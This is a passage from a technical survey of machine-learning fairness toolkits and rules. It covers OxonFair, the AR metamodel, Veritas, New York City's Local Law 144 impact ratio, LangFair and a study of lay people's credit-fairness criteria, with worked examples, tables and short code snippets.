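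Once the program has a table like this for each group, it can evaluate a combination of thresholds by looking up one row per group. With T possible thresholds, k groups and n people, the cost is at most on the order of:

Tᵏ + n log n

The term n log n is for sorting, and Tᵏ is the number of combinations. Recounting everybody for each combination would take n × Tᵏ steps. For 30,000 people, three groups and 100 thresholds, that is about 30 billion steps, compared with about 1.5 million using the tables.

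But the number of combinations still grows exponentially, because each extra group multiplies it by T. With 100 thresholds, two groups have 10,000 combinations and five have 10 billion. OxonFair reduces T by searching coarsely first and then more finely around the promising values, but the growth remains. Delaney and colleagues measured its effect on the Adult data by merging racial groups and enforcing demographic parity:

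| Groups | Fairlearn, seconds | OxonFair's search, seconds | Fairlearn's remaining gap | OxonFair's remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 25.0 | 0.07 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 28.4 | 0.79 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 47.0 | 42.9 | 3.8% | 1.9% |

OxonFair needs another 0.6 seconds to train the model. It is far faster than Fairlearn for up to four groups, but going from four groups to five makes its search 54 times slower. At that rate, searching with six groups would take about 39 minutes. An assessment by gender and race can involve ten groups, as in FairBench's tutorial, and this search couldn't handle them without a much coarser set of thresholds. The remaining gap was smaller for Fairlearn with two or three groups and for OxonFair with four or five. Accuracy was nearly the same throughout.

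### Why the choice of data matters

Delaney and colleagues also compared the two libraries on equal opportunity, the gap in true positive rates. Fairlearn's method enforced the limit on this gap using the training data, while OxonFair used validation data that the model hadn't seen during training. They then measured the gap on separate test data.

| Model and dataset | Toolkit | Gap where enforced | Gap on test data | Accuracy on test data |
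|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | Fairlearn | 0% | 8.8% | 81% |
| | OxonFair | 2.0% | 1.1% | 81% |
| Random forest, Adult | Fairlearn | 0% | 7.5% | 86% |
| | OxonFair | 1.6% | 3.3% | 86% |
| XGBoost, heart attacks | Fairlearn | 0% | 11.8% | 89% |
| | OxonFair | 0.6% | 2.9% | 87% |

Fairlearn's method had nothing to correct because the models had memorised the training data. A model that makes no mistakes on that data has a true positive rate of 100 per cent in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity there. The unfairness appears only when the model makes mistakes on new people.

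This is a useful warning but not a typical comparison of the two libraries. Delaney and colleagues left the models on default settings that allow memorisation, which they acknowledge careful tuning can avoid in tabular data. They removed half of the men without complications from the heart-attack data to create unfairness. They describe the two toolkits as largely comparable for accuracy and a standard fairness measure on ordinary tabular data.

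OxonFair has a clearer advantage for images and text, where large models often memorise their training data. In one experiment, models labelled attributes in photographs of celebrities. For gender-related attributes, OxonFair reduced the gap in true positive rates from 26.4 to 3.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.7 to 85.8 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers required a true positive rate of at least 90 per cent in each group, a rule taken from medical uses. OxonFair's accuracy was 81.8 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for an ordinary model whose single threshold they lowered until it met the same requirement.

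Even a limit enforced on validation data may not hold on new data. For hate-speech detection on Twitter, Delaney and colleagues limited the gender gap to 5 points. The test gap was 2.1 points when they optimized the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but 8.5 points when they optimized accuracy. They attribute the weaker results on text mainly to a shortage of positive examples.

Separate thresholds may also be illegal. Delaney and colleagues describe their method as a form of positive discrimination and warn that many uses would be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. If the bank doesn't know an applicant's gender, OxonFair can use a second model to predict it. Customers may object to this even where the law allows it. The bank's legal expert would need to approve both the limit and this way of meeting it.

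### A feature table about enforcement

In their table of toolkit features, Delaney and colleagues mark AIF360 as supporting neither adjustable fairness criteria nor three or more groups. They list five fairness definitions per method for Fairlearn and more than 14 for OxonFair. Most rows describe mitigation, so the table doesn't show which toolkit can measure the most. For example, AIF360 can measure custom metrics that it can't enforce.

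The table supports the claim that OxonFair users can enforce more kinds of fairness. But OxonFair can't handle individual fairness, and its single threshold per group is known to give suboptimal results for equalized odds, where randomizing some decisions can do better.

Delaney and colleagues hope that policymakers and domain experts will specify measures directly. For now, they would have to write Python or ask a programmer. They could still check the code with the programmer, because it is short and sets both the objective and the limit in one line.

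### The AR metamodel: agents, resources and outcomes

FairBench and OxonFair start from a model's predictions. The AR metamodel starts from people and what they receive, so it can describe a government subsidy as well as a machine-learning system. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, define it, and Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, extend it with more measures and a worked case. A fairness scenario has four elements:

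F = ⟨A, R, A_at, R_at⟩

The set A contains agents, such as families, and the set R contains resources, such as hours of child care. A_at contains the agents' attributes, such as income or need, and R_at contains the resources' attributes, such as value. An outcome is a list of who receives what. A fairness measure assigns each outcome a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

Equality requires every agent to receive the same total value. Equity requires every agent to receive at least what they need:

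Equity = 1 if r(a) ≥ q(a) for every agent a, and 0 otherwise

Here r(a) is the total value that agent a receives and q(a) is what the agent needs. Mendez and Kampik apply this to Australia's Child Care Subsidy, which covers 90 per cent of the cost for a family with an income of up to 83,280 Australian dollars. The percentage falls by one point for every $5,000 above that. With child care at $400 a week, they define a family's weekly need as:

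q = 4 × max(90 − max(income − 83,280, 0) / 5,000, 0)

Suppose the government paid three families $300 a week each:

| Family income | Need per week | Payment per week | Need met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $360 | $300 | No |
| $183,280 | $280 | $300 | Yes |
| $533,280 | $0 | $300 | Yes |

The outcome satisfies equality but not equity, because the poorest family gets $60 less than it needs. But need is defined here as what the subsidy scheme grants. By this measure, a government that follows its own rules always counts as fair, even if poor families can't afford their share of the cost. Criticising the scheme would require a separate definition of need.

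The choice of agents matters too. Dividing the subsidy's budget equally would give about $1,275 a month per family or $896 per child. Families with one child would prefer the first division, and those with more children the second. The AR metamodel makes this choice explicit, whereas in a table of data it may depend on whether a row represents a family or a child.

### Tiles, Soda and what a formal language can check

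Mendez and Kampik express the measures in a framework called Tiles. A tile is a small function with a stated type of input and output, and a measure is a chain of tiles. Equity looks like this:

```text
all-at-least(accumulates(all-agent), needs(all-agent))
```

The chain lists the agents, looks up what each has received and what each needs, and checks that each has received at least as much as it needs. Tiles runs on Soda, a functional programming language, and the software checks that the types match before it runs a chain. For example, it would reject a list of agents passed to a tile that expects quantities. Programmers can also use Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, to prove properties of code written in Soda.

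As with MODNESS, such checks don't catch a measure that is valid but wrong, and several of the published examples have problems. One is supposed to detect violations of equalized odds in a system like COMPAS. It uses the size of the correlation between race and being wrongly flagged as high risk as the fairness score. The metamodel defines 0 as unfair and 1 as perfectly fair, so this score is backwards. It would be 0 if race had nothing to do with wrongful flags, and 1 if every Black defendant and no white defendant were wrongly flagged. Mendez and Kampik avoid this mistake for the Gini index, a measure of inequality, by subtracting it from 1. The COMPAS example also ignores people wrongly rated as low risk, whereas equalized odds covers both kinds of error.

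The 2026 version adds the Theil index, which Mendez and Kampik also subtract from 1 to get a fairness score. The index can exceed 1, so the score can fall below the permitted range of 0 to 1. If one of six households received everything, the index would be ln 6, or about 1.79, and the score would be −0.79.

The 2026 paper also includes a proposition that group fairness prevents envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute. Its loan example contradicts this. Two of three applicants in each group receive loans, so group fairness holds. But Carol in one group is refused and Eve in the other is accepted, although both have the attribute that makes someone eligible, so Carol has reason to envy Eve. Group fairness compares averages, so it can't guarantee that similar individuals get the same result. The proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and formalising it in Lean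 would probably have exposed the gap.

The underlying idea is still useful because need, preference and envy are common in everyday arguments about fairness, and none of the other toolkits can express them. But Mendez and Kampik say they mostly use toy examples, and they haven't tested whether people find Tiles readable. A child-care official could probably follow the equity chain, but writing a new one from basic tiles would require a programmer. Some of those tiles, such as `fold` and `bind`, come from functional programming.

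### A proposal to turn written requirements into checks

Organisations usually write down what software has to do before they choose a metric or a notation. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vague requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". The requirement doesn't specify whether fairness concerns approval rates or errors. "Financial background" could also include income, which a lender needs to consider.

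Ramadan and colleagues argue that a usable requirement has to specify:

- whom it protects
- which characteristics the system shouldn't use to distinguish between people
- which attributes it may use even if they put a protected group at a disadvantage
- which notion of fairness applies

A justified attribute can be a protected one. For example, a licensing authority may refuse to let blind applicants take a driving test.

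FairReq and FairCheck are two proposed tools. FairReq would help an engineer fill in a sentence template using knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked concepts such as laws, protected characteristics and fairness measures. One graph would hold general knowledge and another would cover the domain. FairCheck would compile the finished sentences into machine-readable rules, link them to the software's design and code, and test them automatically whenever a programmer changed the software.

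The checks would cover the whole system around a model. A bank may be legally required to use nationality when assessing money-laundering risk. If that risk score then goes into a model that sets credit limits, nationality can affect credit even though the credit model never receives it. FairCheck is meant to trace this connection through the design, whereas a tool that examined only the credit model's inputs would miss it.

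Neither tool existed when Ramadan and colleagues published the proposal in September 2025. They describe all three phases as plans and report no prototype or test. Ramadan had already helped build MBFair, which checks software designs for violations of individual fairness, but it handles only decisions made by if-then rules, not machine learning. The knowledge graphs may be the hardest part, because somebody has to write down what domain and legal experts know and update the graphs as laws change.

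### Rules about which features a model may use

A bank's lending expert might want to say that a model may use income but not marital status, or that a missed payment should count for less if it happened during an illness. In a credit-rating study, people without technical training wrote criteria about features. Neither FairBench nor OxonFair can express such rules as fairness measures, because their measures depend only on the model's scores or decisions, the true outcomes and the groups. The AR metamodel can record marital status as an attribute of an applicant, but its measures also depend only on who received what.

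Suppose two banks' models give the same applicants identical scores and decisions, but one uses marital status while the other uses income and past payments. Every measure in FairBench, OxonFair or the AR metamodel would have the same value for both banks. Finding the difference would require inspecting the models' inputs or changing an applicant's marital status and running the models again, as Themis does. Ramadan and colleagues' templates could express a rule against using marital status, since they separate forbidden characteristics from justified ones.

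## Toolkits built for one domain: health care, finance, hiring and language models

Most fairness toolkits leave users to work out what unfairness means in their own field. A toolkit built for one field can settle part of this in advance. AequeVox, which tests speech recognition, treats a system as unfair if its accuracy degrades faster for one group of speakers than for another. Singapore's Veritas toolkit for finance specifies the questions a firm has to answer, but not the answers. New York City's law on hiring software prescribes a formula. LangFair, a library for language models, applies a fixed set of measures to a model's responses to the user's own prompts.

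### Veritas: fixed questions and open answers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, leads an industry consortium called Veritas. The consortium turns the principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency into methods that financial firms can follow. It began with two uses of machine learning, credit risk scoring and customer marketing, and published a fairness methodology and open-source code for both, as Corneille reported in *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative* (2021).

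The Veritas methodology has five parts (Li, 2021). A firm describes the system's objectives, examines its data and models for unintended bias, measures disadvantage, justifies its use of personal attributes and examines how it monitors the system. Requiring firms to justify their use of personal attributes is unusual. FairBench and OxonFair, for example, provide no way to include a rule about marital status, but a bank doing a Veritas assessment has to give a reason for using that attribute at all. Assessors can dispute this written reason, which no program can test.

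The firm chooses a metric only after it has defined the scope of the assessment, adapted the questions to its system and gathered the information it needs. It then records which measures it chose and why, and colleagues comment on the self-assessment before the firm reports anything externally. Choosing the metric after this preparation makes sense because even the two original use cases involve different harms. In credit scoring, the harm may be refusing someone who would have repaid. In marketing, one group may never hear about a good offer, or may hear too often about a product that mainly benefits the bank.

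MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022) describes a revised method for firms to define their own fairness objectives and identify the relevant personal attributes. The consortium, which then had 27 members, released a software toolkit with the method. The toolkit calculates fairness metrics, displays the results and has plug-ins for a firm's own IT systems, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. The first version covered only fairness. The second, by a consortium of 31, improves the fairness method and covers the other three principles, according to the same law firm's *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*.

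The bank in the earlier loan example could record, in ordinary language, that the disadvantage it is concerned about is the extra cost of a wrongful refusal, but it would still need code to calculate that cost. An internal reviewer would also have to know enough about metrics to notice if the bank had justified using the metric that made it look best.

### Why insurance needs a different criterion from lending

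A finance toolkit that used one fairness metric for every application would be wrong for some of them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) derives fairness criteria for insurance pricing and finds that sufficiency is suitable but independence and separation are not. Sufficiency here means that people who pay the same premium are equally likely to make a claim, regardless of group.

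The reason is that a premium should reflect the risk a customer brings to the insurer, and groups can differ in risk. In this invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 younger and 1,000 older drivers. The average claim costs $5,000, and each driver pays exactly the expected cost of their own claims:

| | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk drivers, who pay $1,000 | 600 | 200 |
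| Share of high-risk drivers who claim | 20% | 20% |
| Low-risk drivers, who pay $250 | 400 | 800 |
| Share of low-risk drivers who claim | 5% | 5% |
| Average premium | $700 | $400 |
| Share of claimants who had paid $1,000 | 86% | 50% |

Sufficiency holds, but independence fails because younger drivers pay $300 more on average. To close that gap, the insurer would have to charge some people more than their risk warrants and others less.

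Separation does not suit insurance either, because it compares people who had the same outcome. Among drivers who made a claim, 86 per cent of the younger ones had paid the high premium, compared with 50 per cent of the older ones. But whether a particular driver crashes this year is largely luck, which is what people buy insurance against. If a careful driver and a reckless one both crash, that is no reason for them to have paid the same premium. With a loan, by contrast, it is reasonable to ask how often the bank refused people who would have repaid.

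Sufficiency is a weak safeguard on its own. If the insurer ignored individual risk and charged every younger driver $700 and every older driver $400, the premiums would still match each group's average claims. Sufficiency would hold trivially, since no younger driver would pay the same premium as an older one. Yet a low-risk younger driver would pay nearly three times the expected cost of their claims. The metric misses this problem, but a requirement to justify the use of age, like the one in Veritas, would address it.

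### A health-care model that passes on the wrong label

In health care, the choice of outcome variable can cause more problems than the choice of fairness metric. Baumann describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra support, using the cost of their care as a stand-in for their needs. It favoured white patients over Black patients, so fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

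A hypothetical hospital shows how a standard metric can miss this. Among its patients with high needs, fewer Black patients than white patients have high costs, perhaps because Black patients find it harder to get treatment. Every patient with high costs has high needs, and the model selects only high-cost patients.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
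| Patients with high needs | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with high costs | 100 | 160 |
| Patients the model selects | 80 | 128 |
| True positive rate, if the label is high cost | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate, if the label is high need | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Equalized odds holds exactly when cost is the label, because the true positive rates are equal and there are no false positives. When need is the label, the model finds 64 per cent of the white patients who should get support but only 40 per cent of the Black patients. AIF360 or Fairlearn would calculate either set of figures correctly. The error is that the hospital put cost in the outcome column, and a data scientist who received the table from someone else might not notice.

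Statistical parity doesn't use the label, and it would have revealed a problem here. The model selects 8 per cent of Black patients and 12.8 per cent of white patients, a ratio of 0.63. But the metric would mislead a hospital in other cases. If a disease affects 10 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men, even a model that diagnoses every patient correctly would have a ratio of 0.1.

fairMLHealth, from the company KenSci, is one of the few open-source toolkits for health care. Mim and colleagues note that it and LangTest, a toolkit for language models, both came from industry, and they suggest that serving a popular field such as health care may help a project keep its users. Specialising in health care doesn't solve the label problem by itself. If a toolkit offers the standard group metrics and accepts whatever outcome column the user supplies, it will pass the invented hospital's model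 as readily as a general library would. A more useful feature would be a question about what the label measures, with a warning when the answer is cost.

### New York City's impact ratio

In hiring, a city has written the metric into law. Under Local Law 144, employers in New York City may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

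Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The notice gives an example with invented applicants. The software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent), the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group. It selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84.

The auditor has to calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In Fairlearn, if a MetricFrame named `frame` contains only the selection rate, one line is enough:

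```python
frame.by_group / frame.by_group.max()
```

AIF360's disparate impact metric needs more care because it usually combines everyone outside the privileged group. In the city's example, applicants who aren't white have a combined selection rate of 47.1 per cent and a ratio of 0.91, which hides the lower figure for Black applicants.

Splitting the applicants by both sex and race makes some groups very small. The lowest ratio in that part of the example is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the software selected seven out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as Native American women do here, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

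Some hiring software scores candidates instead of selecting them. For such software, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss unfairness at the top of the list. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and they are 90 men and 10 women, women have a ninth of men's chance of an interview.

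The rule also doesn't require ratios for age or disability, and it doesn't account for whether rejected applicants were qualified. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight may not need an audit.

### Where the 0.8 cutoff comes from

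The city's rule sets no minimum ratio. An employer with an audited ratio of 0.4 can meet the audit requirement by publishing that figure, but may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The 0.8 cutoff comes from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as Constangy's *The Big Ten* notes. DCWP cites the section containing this cutoff, 1607.4, as consistent with its calculation. Under that section, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disproportionately excludes a group. A smaller gap can also count under the section if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it involves only a few people.

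An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 can still show that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business, so the ratio alone doesn't establish illegal discrimination. A toolkit that prints "unfair" for any ratio below 0.8 therefore treats the start of a legal inquiry as its outcome. A bank or university that adopts the cutoff is also using a figure that federal agencies chose for employment.

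### Local Law 144 and the federal guidelines in 2026

Local Law 144 has been in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), but New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. Published ratios are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because the city may not have checked that employers calculated them properly.

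Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has agreed to follow most of the audit's recommendations. The agency also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A newer law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect city employees but doesn't change the impact ratio.

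The 0.8 cutoff may soon lose its federal basis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 in its agenda. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC says the change wouldn't affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

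In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) also proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report, a form on which employers count their workers by race and sex. If both federal changes take effect, the impact ratio will still apply because its formula is in New York City's own rule, but that rule takes its groups from a form that employers will no longer have to file.

### LangFair: measures for the user's own prompts

Language models can write letters, sort applications or recommend products, so a toolkit for them can't assume that everyone faces the same risk. LangFair, a Python library from developers at the American health-care company CVS Health, treats a use case as a model together with the kind of prompts it will receive. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, maps each use case to measures with a decision tree, partly modelled on the one in Aequitas:

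| Task | Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | All cases | Toxic content and stereotypes |
| Writing text | The prompts mention a group, and the answers shouldn't depend on it | Differences between answers to paired prompts |
| Classifying people | Groups should receive an outcome equally often | Difference or ratio of the rates |
| Classifying people | Errors matter, and the decision helps people | Gaps in false negatives |
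| Classifying people | Errors matter, and the decision punishes people | Gaps in false positives |
| Recommending items | The prompts mention a group, and the lists shouldn't depend on it | Overlap and order of paired lists |

LangFair can test a language model with pairs of prompts that differ only in words that refer to a group, such as "he" and "she". A bank that uses a model to answer complaints could supply a few hundred real ones, and LangFair would create the pairs and compare the replies.

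*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a class named AutoEval that automates most of the assessment for tasks that involve writing text. The user supplies only the prompts and a connection to the model. AutoEval checks whether the prompts mention a group, creates paired prompts if they are needed, collects the model's answers and calculates the measures. It automates more than AIF360 or Fairlearn does, because the data for the assessment don't have to exist beforehand.

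AutoEval decides whether to compare paired answers only by checking for words that refer to a group. But the decision tree also includes a question about whether the answers should be the same. Bouchard gives the example of medical advice, which may appropriately differ between men and women. A hospital that ran AutoEval on such prompts could get a poor score for good advice, so a clinician would have to interpret the result.

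LangFair's set of measures is fixed, but users can change its word lists and classifiers. It has built-in word lists for gender and for race and ethnicity, and users can supply lists for other attributes. The complaints manager who worried about older customers could write one for age without learning a formal language, although a programmer would probably have to load it. Users can also write code to replace the classifiers that detect toxic language or judge whether an answer is positive or negative.

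Bouchard acknowledges that age and disability are hard to capture with word lists and that the right terms vary between cultures. A list of words such as "she" and "mother" would also miss a prompt that reveals a customer's gender only through a first name.

### When similar answers give different advice

One of LangFair's measures, counterfactual ROUGE-L, compares two answers by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Here L is the length of that sequence, and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the answers:

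Score = 2r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ = L / n₁ and r₂ = L / n₂

A score of 1 means the answers are identical. Suppose a careers chatbot tells a man "Ask for a salary of $90,000" and a woman "Ask for a salary of $70,000". Five of the six words in each answer match, so the score is 0.83. If the chatbot instead told the woman "You should request $90,000", she would get the same advice as the man, but only the figure would match and the score would be 0.20.

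The measure therefore gives unequal advice a much better fairness score than equal advice in different words. LangFair also has a measure that compares the meanings of whole answers. It would probably handle different wording better, but it might still treat a $20,000 salary difference as minor. A careers adviser would want to compare the salaries themselves, which would require a custom metric.

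### Why the prompts matter

Bouchard tested five models from OpenAI and Google on five sets of prompts and collected about 25,000 answers for each combination. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, 18.1 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were toxic, compared with 0.3 per cent on harmless prompts of the same type. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 64.5 and 0.5 per cent.

The ranking of the models also changed with the type of prompt. GPT-4o gave the least toxic answers to the provocative prompts, but GPT-4o-mini gave the least toxic answers to the harmless ones. A bank could not learn from either result how a model treats its customers' complaints, which supports testing on real prompts.

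Bouchard goes too far in concluding that results consistently vary more between sets of prompts than between models. The choice of model can matter a great deal when the prompts are provocative. On those prompts, the share of toxic responses ranged from 18.1 to 64.5 per cent between models. For four of the five models, that 46-point spread is wider than the model's own spread across all five sets of prompts.

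The results for paired prompts are also hard to interpret. In one set, the model completed sentences such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". The paired answers had low similarity, and Bouchard takes this as evidence that the models treat the groups differently. But answers to an open question vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the scores need a baseline from repeated answers to the same prompt.

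LangTest, the toolkit for language models from John Snow Labs, is an alternative to LangFair. Bouchard and colleagues, who developed LangFair, group LangTest with tools that test models on fixed benchmark prompts, but they are describing a competitor, and LangTest's developers present it as a library for custom models. Fixed prompts are useful for choosing between models, because every model gets the same test. LangFair uses prompts that a company collects to represent its own use of a model, which suits a company that already knows what that use will be. Representative prompts are difficult to collect for a public chatbot, whose users may type anything, and nobody can fairly compare the company's scores with those of a company that used other prompts.

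### The price of a built-in definition

| | Fixed in advance | Automated | Open to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | The questions and their order | Metric calculations and charts | Objectives, attributes and metrics, with reasons |
| Local Law 144 | The ratio, the groups and the yearly audit | Nothing by the law itself, though general libraries can calculate the ratio | Additional measures; leaving out very small groups |
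| LangFair | A set of measures for each task | Paired prompts, answers and scores | Prompts, word lists and classifiers |

A built-in definition of fairness saves users from choosing among dozens of metrics and can prevent them from choosing dishonestly. An employer in New York can't replace a poor impact ratio with a more flattering measure, and applicants can compare the ratios that different employers publish. Veritas and LangFair allow more choice, so they protect less against a company that looks for the metric on which it does best.

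A fairness definition that works in one field may fail in another. Bouchard considers equal selection rates appropriate for screening job applicants but not for predicting disease. Even within finance, the criterion that suits insurance differs from those that suit lending. Most open-source fairness projects aren't specific to one domain, so many users will have to adapt a general toolkit.

A built-in definition can also make a disputed choice look like a technical fact. New York's formula compares groups' selection rates whether or not the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants. An employer who sees a ratio of 0.84 on a form isn't told that some people would compare selection rates only among qualified applicants.

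A fairness formula is slow to change when it is part of a law. DCWP published two drafts of its rule and held two public hearings before adopting it, whereas a LangFair user can replace a word list in an afternoon. But the process let applicants' advocates, employers and software companies comment on the formula, which rarely happens when a programmer chooses a library's default.

Prescribing the questions, as Veritas does, seems better where experts disagree about the metric or where one toolkit has to cover several kinds of decision, but a prescribed formula is more useful when the public needs to compare organisations. New York's rule sets only a minimum, so the two approaches can be combined. An employer could publish the required ratios and also measure how often its software rejects qualified older applicants, although someone would have to decide what "qualified" means.

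## A credit-rating study in which lay people wrote their own criteria

Loan applicants rarely have a say in how the lender measures fairness. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training what would make a credit model fair, and helped them turn their answers into criteria that a computer can check. The largest group of criteria consisted of rules about which facts the model may use, rather than about approval rates or errors.

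### From a person's own words to a formula

The study used the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 borrowers by 20 features, such as savings, age and whether the borrower has a registered telephone. The researchers used 80 per cent of the cases to train a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features to predict good or bad credit. The model correctly predicted 76 per cent of the remaining cases.

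Each participant spent about 95 minutes on the study. A researcher explained the features, how much each one mattered to the model and what legally protected features are. The participant then described fairness in their own words. Next, the researcher showed them cards explaining eight standard metrics and introduced a prototype with four modules, where participants could:

1. apply one of the eight metrics to any feature, after choosing which of its values to protect
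2. combine several metrics, for example with "and" or "or"
3. build a new outcome metric from the model's prediction, the true label and conditions on features
4. set rules about features, for example that gender must carry no weight

Participants also chose how far the model could depart from the ideal result and still count as fair. Most allowed between 0 and 20 per cent.

### The 47 criteria

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
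|---|---|---|
| An existing metric as it stood | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model may use features | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric unchanged, only two concerned a legally protected feature (one for age and one for gender). One of the other 13 required that unskilled workers with good credit have the same chance of approval as everyone else with good credit. Luo and colleagues don't count foreign-worker status as legally protected, so some of the 13 may concern it. AIF360 and Fairlearn can both handle unusual groups like these.

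All eight combinations of criteria used "and". For example, one participant wanted a prediction to stay the same if only the person's gender changed, and also wanted men and women to have equal approval rates. A programmer who has both results can combine them in one line of code.

Three of the six new outcome metrics were the model's false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom it predicts to have bad credit. Experts often use this rate, but it counted as new because none of the cards listed it. An overall rate also can't show a gap between groups. If there are equal numbers of men and women with good credit, a model that wrongly predicts bad credit for 10 per cent of these men and 30 per cent of these women has the same overall rate as one that does so for 20 per cent of each.

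That leaves three of the 47 criteria that compare groups in a way the cards didn't include. The study is therefore weak evidence that lay people need new outcome formulas, and much stronger evidence that they want rules about features.

### Equal approval on short loans

One of those three criteria concerns people with bad credit who took out short loans. It requires the model to approve foreign workers and other workers in this position equally often:

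P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration ≤ 24, foreign worker) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration ≤ 24, other worker)

Here 1 stands for good credit and 0 for bad credit, and duration is in months. Luo and colleagues describe the loans as lasting up to one year, but their formula includes loans of up to two years.

The formula compares false positive rates, restricted to short loans. Any toolkit that calculates false positive rates by group can compute it once someone has removed the longer loans. In Fairlearn, the code would be:

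```python
short = duration <= 24
frame = MetricFrame(
    metrics=false_positive_rate,
    y_true=good_credit[short], y_pred=predicted_good[short],
    sensitive_features=foreign_worker[short])
frame.difference()
```

AIF360, FairBench and the Aequitas audit toolkit could do the same with a filtered table. MODNESS could probably express the condition in its own notation, because its groups can combine attributes. Themis couldn't compute the criterion, since the applicants it generates have no true label.

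A bigger difficulty is that the criterion leaves few people to compare. The test data contain only 200 borrowers, and this criterion ignores everyone with good credit or a long loan. If 40 people remained and four of them were not foreign workers, changing one prediction would move the rate for those four by 25 percentage points. When a group was empty, the prototype generated artificial borrowers so that the participant could see a result immediately. Because these borrowers' credit outcomes were also invented, such a result is weak evidence about the model.

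### A ban on three inputs

Another participant wanted the model to do without gender, foreign-worker status and telephone altogether:

Fair = 1 if gender ∉ F and foreign worker ∉ F and telephone ∉ F, and 0 otherwise

F is the set of features used to train the model, and ∉ means "is not in". Checking this rule requires no predictions or true labels, only a list of the model's inputs:

```python
{"gender", "foreign_worker", "telephone"}.isdisjoint(model_inputs)
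```

The line returns `True` if the model uses none of the three. AIF360, Fairlearn, FairBench and OxonFair have no ready-made metric for this, so a programmer would have to run the check separately.

Themis comes closest, since it can change the three fields and count how often the decision changes. But a model that receives gender and gives it no weight would pass this test, although it breaks the ban.

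Ten of the 18 feature rules were bans of this kind. The other eight were more complex. One participant required credit history and savings to count, gender and age not to count, and credit history to count for more than any other feature. Luo and colleagues expressed this as a comparison of the model's weights:

w(credit history) ≠ 0, w(savings) ≠ 0, w(gender) = 0, w(age) = 0, and w(credit history) > w(f) for every other feature f

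Comparing weights makes sense only if the features are on the same scale. Measuring loan duration in years instead of months would multiply its weight by 12 without changing any prediction, and could reverse the ranking. Many complex models have no single weight for each feature, so someone would have to estimate each feature's importance, for instance with the older FairML toolbox.

### What the researchers coded by hand

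The prototype was built for custom criteria, but it could not express a ban on features or a criterion based on the model's accuracy. Participants explained these aloud or sketched them on paper, and the researchers wrote the code during the session. If the accuracy-based criteria were the three false negative rates, the researchers coded about 13 of the 47 criteria by hand. Feature bans were the most popular kind of criterion, and checking one takes a single line of code.

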